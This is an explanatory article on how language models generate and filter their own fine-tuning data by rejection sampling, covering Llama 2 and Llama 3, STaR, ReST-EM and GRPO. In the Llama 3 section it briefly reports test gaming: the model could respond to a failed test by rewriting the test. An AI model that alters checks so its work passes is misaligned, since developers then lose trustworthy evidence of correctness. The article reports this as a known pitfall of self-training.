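# Rejection-sampled self-training: how models curate their own fine-tuning data, and what human work remains

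## Post-training, its human work, and how rejection sampling makes data

Rejection-sampled self-training turns a language model's own answers into training data for that model. The model writes several answers to a prompt (the question or instruction it receives), a filter discards those that fail a test, and developers train the model further on the rest.

Self-made training data is attractive partly because expert annotation is expensive and scarce, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. Their deeper worry is that once a model matches the people who teach it, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. It is harder to settle whether self-made data can replace people, because somebody still has to supply the prompts, and a person or an automated check has to select the good answers.

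### What developers do after the first training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way but doesn't learn to answer questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterward to make it answer them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only the first stage of training, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a string of dates. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that same base model, names Bush, gives his terms of office and stops.

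The simplest part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each word of those answers. They usually don't train it to predict the words of the prompt, so it learns to write answers rather than prompts. Because SFT only trains the model to imitate, it cannot show the model that one answer is worse than another.

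Developers often score answers with a reward model, which is trained on many examples of people choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is two points higher.

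In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers and receives a reward for each, either from a reward model or from a direct check, such as comparing a sum with an answer key. Training then makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern, went through all three stages. By Lambert's account, it used about 10,000 mostly human-written examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for RL. Two years later, Tülu 3 began with about a million SFT examples, most of them written by other models.

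Human annotation, the paid work behind all this, takes several forms:

- Writing prompts. These fix which subjects and skills the model practices.
- Writing answers, which SFT then teaches the model to copy.
- Comparing answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, gives a pair of one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue: one names the scattering of short wavelengths, the other says it is "basically just physics".
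- Checking. This includes working out the correct answer to a math problem, writing the tests that a program must pass, and correcting a flawed solution.
- Setting criteria. People write the instructions for annotators and the principles that a model judge (a language model prompted to grade answers) applies. They also write rubrics, lists of criteria for one task, though models now draft many of these. One rubric in Lambert's textbook, for a prompt asking for museum exhibits, requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period.

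A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert thinks models have largely replaced people in writing SFT answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

### Rejection sampling step by step

In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in this part of post-training. Developers differ on the details, but the procedure is roughly as follows.

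1. Choose the prompts. Many developers reuse those from the SFT stage, at some risk of overfitting.
2. Draw k candidates for each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more.
3. Filter them. An answer key or a test program passes or fails each candidate; a reward model gives each a score, and the developers keep the highest.
4. Remove near-duplicates. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a set of tools for preparing training data, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rejects a new example whose similarity to an accepted one exceeds 0.92.
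5. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers, exactly as in SFT.
6. Repeat, with the improved model writing the next set of candidates.

Rejection sampling discards failed answers, so training on the rest amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which answers that pass get a reward of one and answers that fail get zero. Removing duplicates protects variety, which repeated training on a model's own output can reduce. The extreme case is called model collapse.

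When the filter gives scores, developers must also choose between keeping the best answer to each prompt and keeping the best answers overall. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four candidates each. Keeping the top answer per prompt gives one example for each. Keeping the top five overall gives two for the third prompt, because two of its candidates scored 0.9 and 0.7, and none for the fifth, whose best candidate scored only 0.6. The second rule selects higher-scoring answers but can overrepresent easy prompts.

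"Rejection sampling" has a stricter meaning in statistics. Statisticians use it to sample from a distribution that they cannot draw from directly. They draw from a simpler distribution and accept each draw with a probability that exactly corrects for the difference, so the accepted draws follow the target distribution. With language models, the target is "good answers", and nobody has a formula for that. A pass-or-fail filter gives a fair sample of the model's answers that pass, whether or not they are good.

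Best-of-n selection is easy to confuse with rejection sampling because in both, a model writes several answers to a question and a scorer selects among them. Best-of-n does this while someone is using the model. The user gets the selected answer and the model doesn't change, so it has to generate n answers again for the next question. Rejection sampling generates the extra answers once, then trains the model on the selected ones.

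### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

The amount of data a round produces depends mainly on p, the probability that a single candidate is correct. p varies with both the prompt and the model. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project that trains models to answer questions about weather data, 31.7% of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts passed the filter, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model.

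If each of k independent candidates is correct with probability p, at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 16, a hard prompt with p = 0.05 yields at least one correct answer 56% of the time. A prompt with p = 0.5 almost always does, since all sixteen candidates fail only about once in 65,000 tries.

In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model trained to reorder lists of items wrote eight candidates for each of 6,000 prompts, and the developers kept the first that passed for each prompt. This yielded 1,940 examples, so about two-thirds of the prompts produced none. If all the prompts had been equally hard, p, the chance that a single candidate passes, would be just under 5%.

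Besides coverage, the prompts differ in how many correct answers they contribute. With sixteen candidates per prompt, the hard prompt yields 0.8 correct answers on average and the easier one yields 8. If the developers keep every correct answer, the easier prompt gets ten times the weight in training.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in MetaMathQA, a popular set of GPT-3.5 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The set contained no new solution for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest level. That level had the most problems in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

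Repeating the loop skews the data further toward easy problems. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, ran five rounds with a model that reasons about images, starting from problems spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. Just over half of the self-generated data came from the easiest level and almost none from the hardest. Over the rounds, a growing share came from problems the model already solved every time. Drawing more candidates helped only at the start. After the first round, the model scored 3.89 points higher with 16 candidates per problem than with 4, but after the fifth it scored 0.39 points lower.

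One remedy is to keep sampling on the hard problems until there are enough correct solutions, as Tong and colleagues did. Compared with an equally large set made in the ordinary way, their data raised the average score on six benchmarks by 4.5 points for two general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but by only about one point for stronger models. They also had to generate roughly 150 million candidate solutions. Limiting how many answers are kept for easy prompts takes much less compute, and *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two passing answers per question for this reason.

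Another approach is to choose prompts by their pass rate. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps only prompts that the model solved at least twice and failed at least twice. Experiments in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) support this choice. Gains were small or turned into losses on tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, and they lasted longest on tasks of moderate difficulty. But a rule like this also discards the prompts on which the model has the most to learn.

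### The same filter is least reliable where the model is weakest

So far the filter has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts good answers at rate a and bad ones at rate b. Of all the candidates for a prompt, a fraction pa are good and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)b are bad and pass. The accuracy of the kept data, meaning the share of passing candidates that are in fact good, is therefore

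pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which sounds like a decent filter, sixteen candidates per prompt give these averages:

| p | Good answers kept | Bad answers kept | Accuracy of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% |

On the hard prompt, two thirds of the answers the model would train on are wrong, even though the filter is the same. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that an answer is good by a/b, which is nine here, but the odds start so low that they remain poor. For 90% of the kept answers to be good at p = 0.05 with the same a, the filter could let through only about one bad answer in 190.

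The number of candidates does not appear in this formula, so extra sampling on hard prompts finds more correct answers but collects wrong ones in the same proportion as before. Tong and colleagues could sample more without collecting many wrong answers because they compared final answers with an answer key, which kept b close to zero, though a correct result can still rest on faulty reasoning.

Measured error rates show how much the type of filter matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A rule-based checker with access to the correct answers accepted no wrong solutions and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With the language model's rates, the formula gives kept data that are 52% accurate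 at p = 0.3 and 12% accurate at p = 0.05. Replacing the correct solutions that the rule-based checker rejects takes only more computing time.

The values of a and b also don't stay fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key, and found that the judges had more trouble recognizing correct answers on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that 49.0% of correct answers were wrongly rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest. This seems to happen because a judge tends to solve the problem itself and compare, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong. If a falls to 0.51 in the example above, accuracy at p = 0.05 drops from 32% to 21%.

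The rate b showed no clear trend with difficulty, but it rose steeply with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. With b at 0.83, even a judge that accepted every good answer would raise accuracy from 30% to only 34%. This complicates self-training, because each successful round produces a stronger model whose errors are harder to catch.

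A model can still be somewhat useful as a judge of its own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult math problems, and human annotators determined which steps were correct. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, though, because a judge that approved every step would exactly match the writer's success rate.

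Two experiments on computer tasks suggest that filtering helps mostly where failures are common. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared training on all of a teacher model's attempts with training only on those that passed (this is distillation, not self-training). On the easier tasks, where a little over a quarter of attempts failed, filtering raised the score from 56.0 to 56.4. On the harder ones, where about half failed, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4, a modest gain given the spread of 2 to 3 points reported with each score. In *Dockerless* (2026), training on 16,000 unfiltered attempts at software repairs did not improve the starting model. Training on the 4,000 attempts that a model-based filter ranked highest gave a score of 60.6 on a standard benchmark, compared with 58.2 for 4,000 picked at random.

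It is therefore hard to tell from the label "self-trained" how much a model contributed to its own training. Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement even when teacher models, reward models or outside checkers take part, provided it runs without continuing human annotation. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the model wrote the answers, but the problems and the answer key came from existing datasets. Understanding any such case requires knowing who wrote the prompts, who or what produced and judged the answers, and what went wrong.

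## Llama 2 and Llama 3: human preferences choose among the model's answers

Meta published technical reports on its language models Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in July 2024. Both teams used rejection sampling, filtering the model's answers with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Annotators supplied the prompts for this step. Over the two projects, people wrote fewer of the answers themselves and spent more of their time comparing the model's.

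### Llama 2 stops collecting written answers

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) started with public collections of prompts and answers. Millions of such examples were available, but the team judged many of them too poor and too uniform for training a chatbot. They set them aside and paid vendors for a smaller set, in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. For example, one annotator asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, then wrote the poem. Results improved notably, and the team stopped collecting after 27,540 examples.

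It stopped partly because tens of thousands of examples seemed to be enough. The team had also compared the annotators' answers with the model's on 180 examples by hand, and was surprised to find that the model's were "often competitive". This is weak evidence, since the developers were judging their own model and didn't report how often each side did better. They reached the same view on safety after only a few thousand examples of how to handle dangerous requests, when the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

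Many on the team had at first preferred written answers, which carry more information than a choice between two answers. They changed their minds partly because annotators differ a lot in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers too. Imitation also limits the model to the level of the best annotators, whereas people can judge writing they couldn't have produced themselves.

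### More than a million comparisons

The team moved its annotation budget to comparisons and collected 1,418,091 of them in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, about nine times the total number of written answers.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and chose one. The annotator also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. Annotators followed separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, because an answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as a clear guide to making a bomb. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer.

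Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On comparisons held back from training, the helpfulness model matched the annotator's choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, asked to choose the better answer, scored just over 58% on both. When annotators had called one answer significantly better, the two reward models matched their choice 80.7% and 94.3% of the time, but when the difference was negligible, they did so only about 55% of the time. These filters could usually recognize a clearly worse answer but were of little use for choosing between two good ones. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving Llama 2.

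### Rejection sampling first, reinforcement learning later

Meta trained five versions of the chat model, V1 to V5. In each round of rejection sampling, the latest model generated answers to each prompt, and the team kept the one that the best available reward model scored highest. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated these answers. Meta then trained the smaller models on the selected answers, a form of distillation.

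Until V4 the team used rejection sampling alone. After that, in each round, it also trained the rejection-sampled model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and used the result to write the next round's candidates. Rejection sampling collects all of a round's answers before training begins, whereas PPO updates the model after each small batch of answers, one per prompt, so the next batch comes from a slightly different model.

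PPO can push a model a long way toward whatever the reward model happens to like, including answers that people would rate poorly. The team therefore trained on

reward = score − β × (distance from the original model),

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and β was 0.005 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The score normally came from the helpfulness model. The safety model took over if the prompt was marked as risky or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. In tests, 89% of the answers below that threshold really were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

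Before the team introduced PPO, each version up to V3 learned only from candidates written by the version just before it. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team noticed this by reading its output and did not determine the cause. Each version started again from the base model, which may have made it easy to lose a skill missing from the latest selected answers. From then on, the team also included the best answers from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

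### Why old comparisons go stale

A reward model learns from annotators' comparisons of answers, and it is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones compared. Each round of training changes how the chat model writes, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any that annotators have compared. Touvron and colleagues warn that its accuracy can then fall quickly, and before each new round they collected comparisons of answers from the latest model to prevent this.

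Picking the top scorer makes the problem worse because it favors overrated answers as well as good ones. Suppose a model writes 20 candidates whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds a random error to each. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the winning answer scores on average 2.6 points above the mean candidate but is only 1.3 points better. If unfamiliar answers double the size of the errors, the winner's score rises to 4.2 points above the mean while its real advantage shrinks to 0.8, so anyone who checked only the scores would wrongly conclude that the training data had improved.

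Meta checked for this in several ways. Annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores rose with the ratings. Meta also scored answers with a separate reward model trained on public comparisons and saw no divergence. But Llama 2's lead over OpenAI's ChatGPT was larger when Meta's own reward models judged the answers than when GPT-4 did. Llama 2 still won more than 60% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. Human raters, using a different set of about 4,000 prompts, found the two roughly equal, with Llama 2 winning 36% of the comparisons and tying 31.5%.

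New comparisons also became harder to make as the model improved. Annotators rated far more pairs as nearly equal, and the reward models did little better than guessing on those pairs. Meta responded by asking for more complex prompts.

Comparisons are a recurring cost because, as Lambert points out, they lose value as the model changes, while a written answer can be used with any new base model. He describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. Some later developers doubt that the answers have to come from the current model. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, developers paired answers from a large Qwen 3 model with answers from a very small one, on the theory that a clear difference in quality matters more than which model wrote them. They trained the models directly on these pairs, however, so they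 had no reward model to keep up to date.

### Six rounds for Llama 3

Meta's Llama team repeated the cycle six times for its next family of models, whose largest member has 405 billion parameters. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it, a round went roughly like this:

1. Annotators held conversations with several models and compared two answers at each turn.
2. The team trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs that annotators had rated as close.
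3. The best current chat model wrote candidates for each of the annotators' prompts, typically between 10 and 30, and the reward model selected one.
4. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers together with other, mostly model-written data.
5. It then trained the result on the newest comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without using a reward model. In Meta's tests, DPO needed less computing power than PPO and worked better, especially for following instructions.

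Annotators could now also improve the answer they chose, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change, so some human writing remained as corrections to the model's work. The reward model then learned from three ranked answers, with the edited one on top.

The comparisons and the fine-tuning examples covered different subjects:

| Subject | Share of human comparisons | Share of fine-tuning examples |
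|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Other languages | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.1% |
| Long documents | not listed | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning and tools made up 13% of the comparisons but 36% of the fine-tuning examples, probably because developers can often check such answers without a person, by running a program or consulting an answer key. For general conversation, they had little besides human preference to judge answers by.

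The fine-tuning examples came from three sources: rejection-sampled answers to the annotators' prompts, synthetic data aimed at particular skills, and small amounts of material prepared by people. For languages other than English, 2.4% of the examples came from linguists and native speakers, 18.8% from rejection sampling, 34.6% from translations of synthetic reasoning problems, and 44.2% from existing language datasets.

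### Filtering what the reward model selected

The best of 30 candidates can still be a bad answer, so the Llama 3 team filtered the data again. It used simple rules to curb habits that were common in the early rounds, such as too many emojis and exclamation points, and to limit the share of answers containing phrases like "I apologize".

Two models then graded quality. The reward model approved examples that scored in its top quarter. A version of Llama 3 rated general English answers for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and approved those with full marks. The two graders often disagreed. The team kept any example that either one approved, because this rule found the most good examples in an internal test, though it also keeps examples that either grader approved by mistake. Finally, the team grouped similar conversations and removed near-duplicates, giving priority to examples that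 scored high on both quality and difficulty.

Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each coding answer one point for correctness and one for style, and the team at first kept only answers that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this filter removed too many hard prompts. The team recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed the filter. The judge's filtering had biased the data toward easy prompts, as also happens when a model fails to produce any correct answer to a prompt.

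"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" also reports a failure of self-training. In early experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code did not help and sometimes made it worse, although the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved a lot when trained on code written by a larger model. The team then added outside checks, using software that detects errors in the code and running tests that the model wrote. When a solution failed, the model was given the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction, and the process produced roughly a million training conversations. The checks were imperfect because the model could respond to a failed test by rewriting the test.

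For tool use, such as calling a search engine or running code, the team dropped rejection sampling because it did not improve benchmark results. Annotators instead compared two versions of individual model messages within a task, and edited one when both had serious problems. Before this annotation, the team trained the model on synthetic examples of basic tool use, so annotators had fewer corrections to make.

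### Less writing, more judging

People mostly stopped writing complete answers. Llama 2 still used 27,540 written examples, while Llama 3 relied on small amounts of human-prepared material and on edits to answers the model had drafted. Llama 2 used more than fifty times as many comparisons between answers as written examples, and people continued to compare answers in every round of Llama 3. They also wrote more prompts, because new comparisons needed new prompts, and harder ones as the models improved. People therefore still determined which tasks the model trained on and what counted as a better answer, even though they wrote little of the text it learned from.

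According to Lambert's November 2026 account, developers still use both rejection sampling and human comparisons, but the long series of rounds is no longer the standard design. In several recent recipes, developers train separate specialist models in areas such as math and code, largely with reinforcement learning, and then distill them into a single model.

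## STaR and ReST-EM: keeping the reasoning that reaches a known answer

STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023), two methods for training models to reason, filter with an answer key, whereas Meta's reward models had to predict which answer people would prefer. In both methods, the model writes out its steps before answering, and the developers keep the steps whenever the final answer is right.

### STaR: one attempt, then a hint

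Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps. In 2022, training a model to do this took thousands of worked solutions, which were expensive to write. Questions with only a final answer were much easier to find. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) generated worked solutions to such questions using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten worked examples for most tasks.

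1. The model sees the worked examples and a new question, then writes its reasoning and an answer. It gets one attempt, in which it always picks the most probable next word.
2. If the answer matches the answer key, the attempt goes into the training set.
3. If it doesn't, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. Successful retries also go into the training set, without the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
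4. The developers fine-tune the original GPT-J on this set, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Restarting from the original model each time is meant to limit overfitting. Without hints, a question the model can't solve would never enter the training set. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. When trained without hints, the model mostly had to master numbers of one length before it made progress on the next.

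Zelikman and colleagues also tested CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, only worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on bare answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers alone. The GSM8K result was much weaker. Even with hints, the model found usable solutions to only 28.7% of the training problems.

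Crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones. But the human explanations came from a carelessly written crowdsourced collection, in which "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears over 400 times. Zelikman and colleagues don't take the result as evidence that STaR explains as well as humans do.

### ReST-EM: many attempts and no human solutions

STaR's single attempt gives at most one solution per question in each round. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 attempts per question from Llama models fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions. They kept solutions with the right answer and correct arithmetic, then added one for each distinct sequence of equations to the human-written set. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't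 improve for the 33-billion-parameter one. The larger model got nearly 89 of its 100 attempts right, but they contained only 2.8 distinct solutions per question, compared with 5.3 for the smaller model. Pooling solutions from several models raised the smaller model's accuracy to 49.3%, so variety seems to matter more than the number of correct solutions.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left out the human solutions altogether. They tested their method, ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models with 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to every math problem and 64 to every programming problem. The team checked the math solutions against an answer key and the programs against test cases. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate,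 and fine-tuned the original model on them.

ReST-EM doesn't use hints, because in early experiments they produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had reported the same problem with random sampling and preferred hints. The difference may come from the models. GPT-J, the model used in STaR, could barely do grade-school math, so many of the extra correct answers it reached through random sampling were probably luck.

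ReST-EM improved MATH accuracy by 5.94 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest, which reached 41.9% after three rounds. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so letting the improved model write new solutions helped somewhat.

The self-trained models also clearly outperformed models fine-tuned on the human-written solutions. Self-training had an advantage in that comparison because it could use up to ten solutions per problem, while people had typically written one. To control for this, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which they had at least one correct model solution. They trained one model on a single human solution to each problem and another on a single model solution, picked at random. The model trained on model solutions still performed better.

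The ReST-EM paper, "Beyond Human Data", hypothesizes that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. The text doesn't have to be the model's own, since a smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the largest model's solutions than from human ones. But the two models belong to the same family, so they may write similarly. The test also leaves out about 2,500 problems, a third of the collection, because they had no correct model solution. Human solutions might have been more useful for those problems.

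Each round produces new solutions to the same set of problems. Accuracy on those problems kept rising, but on new MATH problems most of the improvement came in the first round. On APPS, the second round made the model worse, both on new APPS problems and on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH.

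Restarting from the original model helped here too. It gave similar scores on APPS to continuing to train the latest model, and much better ones on HumanEval. Developers haven't settled on restarting, however. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists four later methods that continue from the latest model.

### Why this is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0

Let z be a complete solution to a problem, p(z) the probability that the model writes it, and R(z) its reward: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. The model's expected accuracy on the problem is

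J = Σ p(z) R(z),

summed over all possible solutions. Training should move the model's parameters in the direction that increases J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Because ∇p(z) = p(z) ∇log p(z),

∇J = Σ p(z) R(z) ∇log p(z).

This is an average over the solutions that the model writes, so developers can estimate it by sampling some of them. Wrong solutions contribute nothing because their R is 0. For each right solution, ∇log p(z) is the direction that makes the solution more probable, and SFT on that solution takes a step in this direction. Reinforcement learning that follows this gradient is called policy gradient.

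The match is exact only for a small first step from the model that generated the solutions. STaR takes many steps on the same data, restarts from an older model, and uses the most probable solution instead of a random sample. Zelikman and colleagues therefore call it an approximation.

The formula also shows that the extra weight on easy problems is correct if the goal is to maximize average accuracy. Keeping an equal number of correct solutions for each problem follows the gradient of log J instead. On that scale, raising accuracy from 5% to 10% on a hard problem counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100% on an easier one. A cap like the one in ReST-EM therefore shifts the training objective toward hard problems.

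### What the rejected answers could have taught

In STaR and ReST-EM, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and has no effect on training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also uses wrong answers. It draws a group of candidates for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight candidates are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the wrong ones less likely. If six are right, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73. Groups that are all right or all wrong have no effect.

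How much this adds seems to depend on how fresh the samples are. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on a pool of about 860,000 problems, sampling new candidate answers from the current model at every iteration. Training only on correct answers raised its average on three math benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%, or to 56.1% with a correction for slightly outdated samples. GRPO reached 56.3%. Filtered training improved faster at first, but its answers soon lost variety and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues also found that prompts on which every candidate fails can harm training in simpler reinforcement learning algorithms, and that much of GRPO's advantage over those algorithms comes from ignoring such prompts.

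Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap when the candidates were sampled only once, from the starting model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on at most 100 problems, which involved applying a series of filters and operations to a range of integers. With a mix of easy, medium and hard problems, GRPO scored 78.8% on new problems, compared with 69.6% for filtered fine-tuning and 67.3% for the untrained model. GRPO scored higher even though both methods had 19,200 candidates and only filtered fine-tuning had its settings tuned. With a subset of 73 problems that the model sometimes solved, the gap was 10.9 points, and three rounds of resampling narrowed it by 3.2 points.

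Not all of this gap comes from ignoring wrong answers. GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times and used a higher learning rate. Chaudhry didn't cap the number of solutions per problem, so only 595 of the 7,961 solutions kept in the mixed set came from hard problems, and most of GRPO's gain was on hard test problems. The experiment covers one artificial task and one small model. Together with the results of Xiong and colleagues, it suggests that discarding wrong answers does little harm when the model keeps writing new candidates, but that training on a single batch of old candidates is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning.

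GRPO improved the model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt, but neither method taught it to solve problems it could not already solve. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model solved 98% of a set of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both 6s. The answer is correct, so it passes the filter, and the model then trains on a rule that fails for almost any other fraction. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six types of flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

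Hints can lead to the same problem. One STaR question asks where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer key lists "train station". A model that had seen hints during training wrote that the airport is a place where people wait for flights, but then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station".

Filtering by the final answer is especially likely to keep bad reasoning on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option. Suppose that a model reasons correctly on 30% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets another 14% right by luck, so about a third of the kept solutions are lucky guesses. If it reasons correctly on only 5%, that share rises to 79%. Zelikman and colleagues warn that the problem is even worse for yes-or-no questions, and they don't settle how to filter out the bad reasoning.

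Harder answer formats don't solve the problem. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models gave the right final answer to 117, but the reasoning was sound in 49.6% of those cases. It was sound in none of the 13 cases from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were hard and the standard was strict, with a correct guess from a pattern counted as a failure, so unsound reasoning is probably much rarer on schoolbook exercises.

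One likely cause is memorization. Mang and colleagues asked a 4-billion-parameter model for final answers with no reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely outputs for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right answer without justification. The model may have seen these problems before and recalled the answers, and checking against an answer key can't detect this.

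Checking the reasoning can catch some flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, and trained a reward model to grade whole solutions against it. In reinforcement learning, this reduced unjustified jumps by 71% compared with rewarding the final answer alone. The filter then depends on another model's judgment, which can also be wrong.

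### Too many easy examples

Capping the number of correct solutions per problem can improve results substantially. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training models to verify code, filtered training scored 51.2 when it used all correct responses and 67.2 when it used at most five per prompt. But a cap can't supply solutions to problems the model never solves.

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, looked for such solutions among the failed attempts. They worked mainly with GSM8K and with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Their models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model first trained on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then wrote ten solutions to each of about 8,000 further MedQA questions. For more than 500 of these questions, all ten solutions were wrong even from the largest model. One round of STaR lowered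 the smallest model's MedQA accuracy from 38.1% to 36.0%, and after three rounds its accuracy was barely above the starting level.

In some failed attempts, the model reaches the right answer partway through and then abandons it. Zhong and colleagues search each failed attempt for a step that states the correct answer, cut everything after it, and have the model give its final answer from there, up to five times. If the answer is correct, they keep the shortened solution.

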